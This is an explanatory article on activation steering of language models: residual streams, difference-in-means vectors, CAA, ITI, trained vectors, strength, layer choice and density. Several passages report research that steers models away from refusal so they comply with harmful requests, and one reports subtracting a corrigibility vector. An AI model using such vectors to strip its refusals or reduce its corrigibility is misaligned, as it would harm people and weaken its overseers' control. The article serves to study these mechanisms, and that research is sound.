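# Steering language models with activation vectors and inserted modules: SADI, LLM-CAS and T-Patcher

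## Hidden states and the places where they can be changed

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the intermediate numbers it computes between receiving the input and producing the next word. The user's request and the model's trained weights stay the same. Researchers have used this method to make answers more truthful, alter their tone, and induce or suppress refusals of harmful requests. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example in language processing, the "sentiment neuron" of 2017. Researchers could push generated text toward a chosen sentiment by fixing the value of this single unit.

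The simplest current method adds one fixed vector to the model's internal state on every input. SADI rescales a selected set of activations, LLM-CAS uses a trained policy to perturb neurons, and T-Patcher inserts a new neuron that fires on inputs resembling a known mistake. Comparing these methods requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

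### The residual stream and the attention heads

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a learned table. A stack of layers then revises these lists. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and its length is the model's width, d. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the width as hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

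Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward layer. Neither overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a vector of width d and adds it to what is already there:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a vector added at layer 10 is still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between adds its negative. A change at one layer can therefore influence every later computation on that token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models normalise the hidden state to a roughly standard length before each block, so the effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the rest of the sum.

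Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one token to another. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For token i, a head scores every token j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights a_ij that sum to one, and adds a mixture to token i's stream:

head output at i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV

The weights a_ij determine where the head attends. Some heads, for instance, attend to the token just before the current one. The matrix W_OV, fixed during training, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable, which matters for steering. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, while holding all attention scores at the values they had without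 the steering vector. Performance fell by only 8.83%. The heads attended to the same words as before but copied something different from them. Refusal is only one behaviour, and others might depend more on where heads attend.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. Write q for the hidden state that enters it. Then

a = Act(q·K + b)

output = a·V

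Each column of the matrix K is one neuron's key. The product q·K compares the hidden state with every key and gives a large number where the two point the same way. The bias b raises or lowers each neuron's threshold, and the function Act, in its simplest version, replaces negative results with zero. The result, a, lists one activation per neuron. Each row of V is one neuron's value, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Some models also add a constant vector. A feed-forward layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

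In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested how closely feed-forward layers resemble a memory. They took a 16-layer model with d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer, picked the keys of ten random neurons in each layer, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by the passages. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers the patterns had more to do with meaning, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

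The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens, then checked whether the top token was the one that had actually followed the key's strongest passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 upward the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons still did not fit a simple rule such as "after this pattern, predict that word". A single neuron also does not usually determine a prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron in it, active or inactive. Neurons can also respond to several unrelated things, because models store more features than they have neurons (superposition). These findings are a reason for caution about any method that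 relies on a behaviour being located in one place.

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated variant of the layer, for which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. Each neuron there has two input vectors, and the model multiplies the two results to get the activation. The output is still a weighted sum of values. (This built-in gating is an ordinary part of the model and is separate from the gates that interventions use.)

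Since the output is a sum, anyone can extend it by one term. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, the paper that introduced T-Patcher, add a neuron with key k_p, bias b_p and value v_p, and obtain

new output = old output + a_p·v_p, where a_p = Act(q·k_p + b_p)

No existing weight changes, and wherever a_p is zero the layer's output is exactly what it was.

### Where an intervention can land

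An intervention can act on the output of a single attention head, which often has just 64 or 128 entries before it is projected back to full width. It can also act on the activations a inside a feed-forward layer, on the output of the attention or feed-forward block, or on the residual stream. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that most existing methods treat a whole block's output as one unit, and that SADI can work on attention, feed-forward or residual-stream activations.

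Where a method changes the hidden state limits what it can affect. Adila and colleagues compared three sites: before the feed-forward layer, directly after it, and after the whole block, where the layer's output has been added back to the residual stream. In a Llama 3.2 model, feed-forward outputs were only 40–70% of the size of the block's output, so a change confined to them misses what the residual stream carries past the layer. They trained a change at the third site and came, on average, within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trainable parameters. Their change depends on the hidden state, though, so the result does not carry over to a fixed vector.

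What it means to change "one coordinate" also depends on location. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the residual stream were rotated, mixing all of its coordinates together, and the surrounding matrices were rotated to match, the model would behave just as before. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no guaranteed meaning. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a single feed-forward activation is more likely to mean something by itself, because Act operates on each activation separately and a rotation would disturb that. They reserve the word "neuron" for these activations, while *GAPS* (2026) uses it for any coordinate of a hidden state.

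Doubling one feed-forward neuron changes only one of the thousands of numbers in a, but it also adds a multiple of that neuron's value vector to the residual stream, which generally changes all d entries there. A claim that an intervention is sparse therefore means little unless it specifies which activation it refers to.

### One form for every intervention

All of these interventions fit a single expression:

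h' = h + g(h)·u(h)

Here h is the activation before the intervention, h' is the activation after it, and u(h) is the change. The gate g(h) is a number that sets whether, and how strongly, the change applies. Adding a vector v at strength α means setting u = αv and keeping g at 1. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses this additive rule as its basic setting and lists newer work that scales or rotates activations instead, which requires a u that depends on h. *GAPS* describes gates that range from 0 to 1 and vary from token to token. A neuron's activation can also serve as a gate, and it may exceed 1.

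A similar expression appeared earlier in work on small trainable modules. In *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, He, Ma and colleagues (2021) showed that several seemingly unrelated modules all add a modification to a hidden state. One of them, prefix tuning, gives attention heads extra learned vectors to attend to. He and colleagues proved that this moves a head's output a fraction λ of the way toward a learned result. The fraction λ depends on the input and corresponds to g.

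As a piece of theory the expression is empty, since one can describe any change at all as h' minus h. It earns its keep by separating the change from the condition for making it. Two coordinates are enough to see the difference. Take two inputs, one with the hidden state (2, 1) and the other with (−1, 3):

| Intervention | u(h) | g(h) | (2, 1) becomes | (−1, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector (1, −1) at strength 2 | (2, −2) | 1 | (4, −1) | (1, 1) |
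| Double the second coordinate | (0, h₂) | 1 | (2, 2) | (−1, 6) |
| Insert a neuron with key (1, 0), bias −1 and value (0, 4) | (0, 4) | max(0, h₁ − 1) | (2, 5) | (−1, 3) |

The added vector moves both states by the same amount in the same direction, regardless of their starting values. Doubling moves the second state three times as far as the first, because its second coordinate was three times as large. If that coordinate had been zero, doubling would have done nothing, and if it had been negative, doubling would have pushed it further down. Rescaling can only amplify what the input has already produced. The inserted neuron doesn't change the second state, because that state's first coordinate, −1, is below the neuron's threshold. The neuron acts only when the first coordinate exceeds 1, and its effect grows as the coordinate rises, so a first coordinate of 3 would add (0, 8). In a real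 model, the neuron applies its key to the hidden state just before the feed-forward layer and adds its value to the stream just after that layer, which the table doesn't show.

### Four questions to ask of any method

A steering method can be described by which coordinates it changes, which inputs it acts on, what sets the size of the change, and what had to be trained.

In the table, the added vector changes every coordinate on every input, and a person sets the size of the change by choosing the strength. Doubling also acts on every input, but it changes only one coordinate, and the size of the change depends partly on the input. The inserted neuron acts only on some inputs, and its activation sets the size of the change. The neuron's value has a single nonzero entry in this example but could have thousands in practice.

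People call an intervention "sparse" when it changes few coordinates, but also when it acts on few inputs. Used without qualification, the word means that few coordinates change. An intervention that acts on few inputs is conditional, and on those inputs it may change as many coordinates as any steering vector. The two properties vary independently, so evidence for the benefits of one is not evidence for the benefits of the other.

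The methods also differ widely in how much training they need. A steering vector may need none, since it can be computed by subtracting one average activation from another (a difference in means), while an inserted neuron needs a key, a bias and a value fitted to the mistake it is meant to correct.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and weight editing

Prompting changes the model's input text. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights through further training, which affects every later run. Overwriting existing weights, a common way to correct a single fact, replaces a small chosen set of them and lasts until someone restores the originals. An intervention on activations stops when the operator switches it off. Ostermann and colleagues therefore recommend it for contextual, conditional or temporary changes, and recommend training the weights for global and persistent ones. T-Patcher falls between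 these categories because its new neurons stay in the model but leave the original weights unchanged.

Steering is closer to weight editing than it looks. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a layer computes W·h + b, adding a steering vector to its output is the same as adding that vector to the bias b. A vector that is always on is therefore, in effect, an edit to one set of weights. Fine-tuning W can do more, because the resulting change in the output depends on h, whereas a steering vector without a gate adds the same change for every input. LoRA can also do more than a steering vector, and it trains fewer numbers than full fine-tuning by using two thin matrices in place of one full one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full update to W and b involves about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 8 involves 65,536, and a steering vector involves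 4,096.

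## Steering vectors: one fixed direction added to every input

A steering vector v is a list of d numbers that a researcher computes in advance and then adds to the hidden state at a chosen layer, every time the model runs:

h' = h + α·v

A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The method adds the same vector to every input, whether the question is about cooking or explosives. The user still has to find a good direction, a layer to add it at, and a sensible strength.

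### Difference in means

The usual way to find a direction starts from contrastive pairs. Suppose the model reads a question followed by its right answer, and then the same question followed by a wrong one. The two hidden states have a great deal in common, such as the topic and the wording. Write c_i for what the two inputs of pair i share, b for the part that marks an answer as right, and e for whatever is left over. As an idealisation,

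h_i⁺ = c_i + b + e_i⁺

h_i⁻ = c_i + e_i⁻

Subtraction removes c_i, whatever it was:

h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ = b + (e_i⁺ − e_i⁻)

The leftovers differ from pair to pair, so averaging over n pairs shrinks them while b stays:

v = (1/n) · Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) ≈ b

The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, hence the name. Here are three pairs with hidden states of three coordinates:

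| Question | With right answer | With wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 5) | (1, 2, 5) | (2, −1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 4, 2) | (−3, 4, 3) | (3, 0, −1) |
| 3 | (6, −1, 1) | (5, 1, 0) | (1, −2, 1) |
| Average | (3, 1.33, 2.67) | (1, 2.33, 2.67) | (2, −1, 0) |

The third coordinate varies a lot between questions but is unrelated to whether the answer is right, so it cancels out, leaving a 0 in the steering vector (2, −1, 0). Adding this vector at strength 2 to a new input's hidden state (1, 1, 1) gives (5, −1, 1).

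The derivation assumes that b is the same for every pair. If the direction separating right from wrong answers is different for history than for arithmetic, the average mixes the two and may not suit either subject.

The examples need not come in matched pairs. For refusal, Cheng and colleagues averaged over 128 harmful instructions and 128 unrelated harmless ones. The shared part then cancels only to the extent that the two sets are similar on average, so any systematic difference in topic or length ends up in the vector. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) went further and used 500 texts that the model had generated from an empty prompt as negative examples.

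### Three methods from 2023

Earlier researchers had run a separate gradient descent search to find each steering vector. In 2023, three papers showed that a subtraction can be enough, and most current practice comes from them.

Activation Addition needs a single pair of short prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", padded them to the same number of tokens, and subtracted one residual stream from the other at a chosen layer. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the user's prompt at that layer. With this vector, a model continuing "I hate you because" produced a declaration of love. With a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its completions at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.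 The method's weakness is that a single pair can't average out other differences between the two prompts, so the vector includes those too.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Their method, CAA, builds its vector by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is a two-option question with "A" appended in one input and "B" in the other, so the inputs differ in just one token. The researchers record the residual stream at that token. The letters also affect the activations, and this effect averages out only if each letter matches the target behaviour about equally often. During generation, the researchers add the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

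They tested seven behaviours in two Llama 2 chat models. In the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. A system prompt asking for the behaviour gave a probability of 0.79 on its own and 0.93 when combined with adding the vector. Adding the sycophancy vector barely changed the sycophancy score, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when it should have risen.

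Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) acts on attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and recorded every head's output at the end of each question with an answer attached. For each head they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output:

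new head output = old head output + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, so α is measured in standard deviations. They chose α = 15.

Li and colleagues used probes to choose which heads to shift, but the probes' weights worked poorly as directions for the shift. With the strength tuned separately for each kind of direction, difference in means raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probes' weights and 31.2% for random directions. The choice of heads also mattered, since shifting all heads gave 35.4%. Spreading the same number of changed coordinates over many heads, instead of changing whole heads, gave 39.2% and badly damaged the model's ordinary predictions.

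| | Activation Addition | CAA | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One pair of short prompts | Hundreds of two-option questions | Labelled answers to TruthfulQA questions |
| Component | Residual stream | Residual stream | Outputs of 48 attention heads |
| Layer | One, found by search | One, found by search | Wherever the selected heads are |
| Tokens changed | Some positions in the prompt | All tokens after the prompt | Repeated for each token generated |
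| Size of the change | Coefficient times the raw difference | Coefficient times the mean difference | 15 standard deviations per head |

ITI changes only some attention heads and leaves most alone. Each selected head adds its shift to the residual stream, and Li and colleagues point out that the shifts in one layer add up to a single constant vector. ITI is therefore equivalent to adding one ordinary steering vector at each affected layer, for every input.

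### Vectors learned by training

Difference in means doesn't use the model's subsequent output, so a direction that separates two sets of activations well may not be the one that changes the output most. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that vectors taken from activation differences can miss the intended behaviour, and proposed training the vector instead. Gradient descent adjusts the d entries of v while the model's weights stay fixed.

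The simplest objective is next-token prediction. The researcher collects responses y that show the behaviour and minimises

−Σ_i log p(y_i | prompt, y_1 … y_(i−1), with αv added)

This raises the probability that the steered model gives to each token of those responses. Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, a winner y_w that shows the behaviour and a loser y_l that doesn't. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), the method of the 2024 paper, computes

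Δ = log [p_v(y_w) / p(y_w)] − log [p_v(y_l) / p(y_l)]

where p is the probability under the unsteered model and p_v the probability under the steered one. Δ is positive when the vector has helped the winner more than the loser. Training minimises −log σ(β·Δ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β, typically 0.1, controls how far the steered model may drift from the original. At random, about half of the training steps subtract the vector and swap winner and loser, so that one vector works in both directions.

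*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparison with the unsteered model makes the vector less effective. People often want steering to produce responses that the unsteered model would almost never give, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper's objective, RePS, drops the comparison, corrects for the length of the responses, and gives the preferred response more weight when the unsteered model assigns it a low probability.

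The gains can be large. Wu and colleagues scored vectors from 0 to 2 on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. The score combines ratings for the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, BiPO scored 0.22, difference in means 0.32, next-token training 0.79 and RePS 0.89. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08, and prompting beat the best steering vector in five of the six combinations of model and layer.

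Training the steering vector brought little or no gain for refusal. Cheng and colleagues steered models away from refusal and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, compliance was 80% with difference in means, 84% with next-token training and 80% with preference training. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 85%, 83% and 81%. Perhaps refusal is an easy case because safety training has already given it a clear direction, whereas many AxBench concepts are narrow topics.

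### Choosing the layer

Researchers mostly choose the layer by trying them all. In CAA's sweep, steering had the most effect at about the same depth for all seven behaviours, around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and usually layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. Part of the reason is that the activations for positive and negative examples only begin to separate about a third of the way through the network. The change is sometimes abrupt. For refusal in the 7B model, they were still mixed at layer 9 and clearly separate at layer 10. A vector taken from a lower layer therefore has little difference to capture, while one added near the top leaves few layers to turn it into text.

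Later results are mostly similar. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) trained BiPO vectors for relationship-seeking behaviour at seven layers of an 8B Llama model and nine layers of a 70B one, and found that intermediate layers worked best. The wedding vector is an exception, since it worked even at the first layer of GPT-2-XL and was strongest at layer 6 of 48. A topic depends largely on individual words, which could explain why steering towards one works at such early layers.

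Cheng and colleagues automated the search. They computed a candidate vector for each layer and for several token positions at the end of the prompt. They scored each candidate on validation prompts by how well it induced refusal when added and prevented it when subtracted. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, as well as any direction whose removal changed the model's output on harmless prompts too much. The selected vectors came from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B.

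### Why too much strength ruins the text

Too little steering strength has no visible effect, and too much destroys the output. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of personality traits. The trait became more pronounced at first, peaked at low to moderate strength, and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell toward zero. A minority of traits, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. ITI's score for true and informative answers also rises and then falls as strength increases. At high strength, the model answers more and more questions with "I have no comment", which isn't false but gives no information.

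The collapse follows from normalisation. Suppose two prompts produce the hidden states (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, and let the steering vector v be (1, 0). At strength 1, the states become (4, 4) and (−3, 3), still at right angles. At strength 100, they become (103, 4) and (96, 3). Once the model scales these to length 1, they are roughly (0.999, 0.039) and (1.000, 0.031), which are nearly identical.

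Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a full transformer, as the strength α grows, the prediction approaches one that depends only on the steering vector v and not on the prompt. Every later block normalises its input, which limits the size of what it can add, so a large enough αv outweighs what the blocks add. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for a "joy" vector, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a "math" vector, whatever the text was about.

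They also analysed moderate strengths, in a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and training has fitted the data perfectly. As the strength grows, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a range of strengths where the concept dominates and the text still varies. The position of the peak depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

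Even gentle steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The standard measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, so a small step in any direction can only raise it, and near zero the increase grows with the square of the steering strength α. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the increase to about a quarter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven language models and consistently found a U-shape around zero and a plateau at large strengths. They suggest first finding the largest α at which the output has not yet degenerated, then choosing the value below it that produces the most of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a fixed limit.

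At working strengths the damage can be small. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) measured a drop in mean fluency from 4.16 to 3.98. The safe range does vary, though:

- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that one steering method lengthened responses from about 360 to 1,000 tokens once the coefficient for compassion reached 4. Steering for honesty left the length stable.
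- *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered models toward different types of question. Fluency gave way sooner for some types than for others, possibly because the unsteered model rarely produces those types.
- *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) added the vector to a random share of the tokens. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, rose with that share, and so did repetition. The best strength went up as the share went down. (The "sparse" steering of its subtitle refers to tokens, and each steered token still gets the whole vector.)

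### Angle and length

α is hard to interpret on its own. ITI's α of 15 is measured in standard deviations, while CAA's α of 1 multiplies a raw difference in activations, and the effect of either depends on the hidden state the vector is added to. Adding a vector changes both the length of the hidden state and its angle to the steering direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates these two changes.

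Let r be the length of the hidden state, let s be the steering direction scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them (1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles, −1 if they are opposed). After adding αs,

new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine = (rc + α) / new length

Adding a fixed vector shifts every token's hidden state by the same amount, but it can rotate them by different angles. For example, if two hidden states of lengths 10 and 40 are both at right angles to the unit vector s, adding 10·s rotates the first by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%, but rotates the second by only 14 degrees and lengthens it by 3%.

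To test whether the direction or the length of a hidden state encodes a concept, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Probes given only the direction did about as well as probes given the full hidden state, while those given only the length stayed near chance.

The length of the hidden state affects fluency. Some recent methods rotate the hidden state toward the concept and keep its length fixed, which is meant to keep the text fluent. Aparin and Gaintseva compared such a rotation with adding a vector scaled at each token to reach the same angle. At large angles, the rotation harmed perplexity and general knowledge much more than the addition did. They also tried rotating every hidden state to a cosine of 0.7 and then stretching it by 20%. Compared with no stretching, this lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed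 scores on the steered behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

They hypothesize that a hidden state of fixed length has limited room. At a cosine of 0.7, the part at right angles to the concept shrinks to about 71% of the total length, and it must hold everything else the model needs to track. Stretching the hidden state by 20% brings that part back to 86% of the original length. The experiments used only difference-in-means directions and one layer per model, three-quarters of the way up, so the best amount of stretching may well differ in other settings.

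### From the added vector to the output

An added vector passes through many attention heads and feed-forward layers between the steering layer and the output. Cheng and colleagues traced this path for refusal, the only concept they tested.

They treated the model as a network of connections from the output of one component to the input of a later one. They estimated how far the prediction would move toward the steered answer if only a given connection carried its steered value, and repeated this for every connection. They then built a circuit from the highest-scoring connections, kept all the others at their unsteered values, and measured how much of the steering effect remained. Recovering 85% of the effect took about 900 of 8,790 connections (10%) in Gemma 2 2B, about 13,500 of 124,441 (11%) in Llama 3.2 3B, and about 16,100 of 195,865 (8%) in Qwen 3 8B. The connections outside the circuit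 recovered almost none of the effect by themselves. The totals include only connections from the steering layer upward, because steering changes nothing below that layer.

The test with frozen attention scores, described earlier, was one of four. In each, Cheng and colleagues let the vector into the model but blocked one route to the output:

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering performance |
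|---|---|
| Changes to attention scores | 8.83% |
| All changes to what the heads copy | 64% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to what the heads copy | 47% |
| The vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward layers' input | 45% |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. The contrast between the first two rows is less surprising once one writes out what a head does with a vector that is present at every token. Leaving normalisation aside,

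Σ_j a_ij · (x_j + αv) · W_OV = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV + α·v·W_OV

because the attention weights a_ij sum to one. The last term is the same wherever the head attends. Normalisation multiplies it by a factor that depends on the input but leaves its direction alone. Each head thus adds its own fixed translation of the steering vector to the stream. Cheng and colleagues converted these translations into words, and one head in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B gave "prohibition" and "forbidding". In some cases the translations were readable even though the steering vector itself, converted the same way, gave gibberish.

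The route also depended little on the method used to obtain the vector. In both Gemma and Llama, the vectors from difference in means, next-token training and preference training pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

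Some of the agreement between the three vectors may come from their shared data and starting point, which weakens this last result somewhat. The training examples for two of the vectors showed compliance with harmful requests, and Cheng and colleagues produced them by steering with the third, the difference-in-means vector. All three vectors also act at the same layer.

### The same push for every input

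The main objection to a fixed vector is that it does not adapt to the input. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested CAA with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions, each about a different behaviour. On average, steering raised the score of the answer that matched the behaviour relative to the other answer, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, the level expected by chance from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

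Noise in the vector does not explain this. With a few hundred training examples, vectors computed from different samples were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Changing the training prompts didn't help. Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and appended answers. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they succeeded and failed on the same datasets.

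Agreement among the pair differences, meaning whether b is the same for every pair, did predict success. In the small example above, the three differences have cosines of 1.00, 0.85 and 0.73 with their average, which is close agreement. In the least steerable datasets, many differences were nearly at right angles to the average. A second predictor was how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. Both predictors take little compute and can be checked before any steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2026) concludes that a constant shift is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent along one straight line.

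*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped the prompts on which steering failed to produce the target word. In the most common group, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the type of task, the prompt's hidden state pointed against the steering direction before steering. A push large enough for an average prompt can be too small for such a prompt, and increasing it enough to work there would overshoot on the rest. In another 10–27% of failures, the model was highly sensitive to small disturbances of any kind, and steering had almost no effect.

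Most of the reliability evidence comes from one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions at a single steering strength. It is unclear whether larger models are easier or harder to steer. A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports that the usable range of strengths was narrower in larger models, but its tests were small.

Always being on can also be an advantage, because a user can override a system prompt with another instruction but cannot switch off a vector that way. Wu and colleagues used either a system prompt or steering to suppress certain kinds of output in Gemma 3 models, then had users instruct the model to ignore its system prompt. In the 12B model, the suppression score was 0.87 for the RePS vector and 0.43 for a system prompt placed before the user's message.

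In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included Mark Kurzeja reported on steering two production models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, with vectors trained by a bidirectional preference method. On the first version of the models, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% and mostly preserved other capabilities. Prompting was much more effective on the second version, where the vectors no longer beat it, and the team ended the project. The team called the result largely negative, though it doubted that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness and remained interested in trained vectors that act only under certain conditions.

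## Why steering directions have thousands of nonzero entries

In a model of width 4,096, a steering vector usually has about 4,096 nonzero entries. Subtracting one average of measured activations from another almost never gives an exact zero, because the two averages almost always differ at some decimal place. Vectors found by training have just as many nonzero entries. The behaviour might involve every coordinate, or it might depend on only a few while the rest hold noise. In the second case, one could steer by changing only those few.

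### What density measures

A steering vector's density can be measured by the smallest number of coordinates that hold a given share of its squared length, Σ v_i². This works better for comparing vectors than the literal definition of density, the share of entries that are not zero, because that share is close to 100% for almost any steering vector. For example, the vector (3, 1, 0.1, 0.1) has no zeros, but its first two coordinates account for 10 of its squared length of 10.02.

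*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to the refusal directions of four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. Between 51% and 54% of the coordinates held 95% of the squared length. By this measure, the directions were nearly as dense as a vector of random draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which needs about 55% of its coordinates. The entries of the refusal directions also roughly followed a Gaussian distribution, apart from between one and eight very large entries per model.

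### The count depends on where one counts

Rotating the coordinate system can turn the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). Some rotation will likewise leave any steering vector with just one nonzero entry. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no guaranteed meaning, so the number of nonzero entries a steering vector has in them is partly arbitrary.

The same change can also be sparse in one part of the model and dense in another. For example, changing a single feed-forward neuron can change many entries of the residual stream, because the change is passed on through the neuron's value vector.

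Sparse autoencoders give another example. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* builds steering vectors from such a dictionary:

v ∝ W_dec · z

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of z sets how much of that feature to use. Only a few entries of z are nonzero, but even one produces a vector with d nonzero entries. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* that features that are sparse in a learned dictionary are dense in the model's own coordinates.

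Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were feed-forward activations than when they were entries of the feed-forward layers' outputs, even though a single matrix multiplication turns the activations into the outputs.

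### Superposition

The usual explanation for dense directions is superposition. In a space with d coordinates, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more than d features must use directions that overlap slightly. Three features in two dimensions could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Only the first lies along a coordinate axis. Activating it at strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the others. With more dimensions, the overlap can be much smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

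Superposition means that some features must share coordinates, but it doesn't require each feature to have thousands of nonzero entries. For example, 4,090 coordinates can be split into ten blocks of 409, numbered 0 to 9. Each feature is defined by two whole numbers a and b, both from 0 to 408, and has ten nonzero entries, one in each block i at position a + b·i (starting again from zero after 408). There are 409² = 167,281 ways to choose a and b, which gives more than 40 times as many features as coordinates. Because 409 is prime, any two features share at most one coordinate, so if all the nonzero entries are equal, no two features have a cosine above 0.1.

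Another reason real directions are dense is that little in the residual stream favours its coordinate axes. A direction chosen without regard to the axes has roughly Gaussian entries, and almost none of them are zero. This would be true even if the model had fewer features than coordinates.

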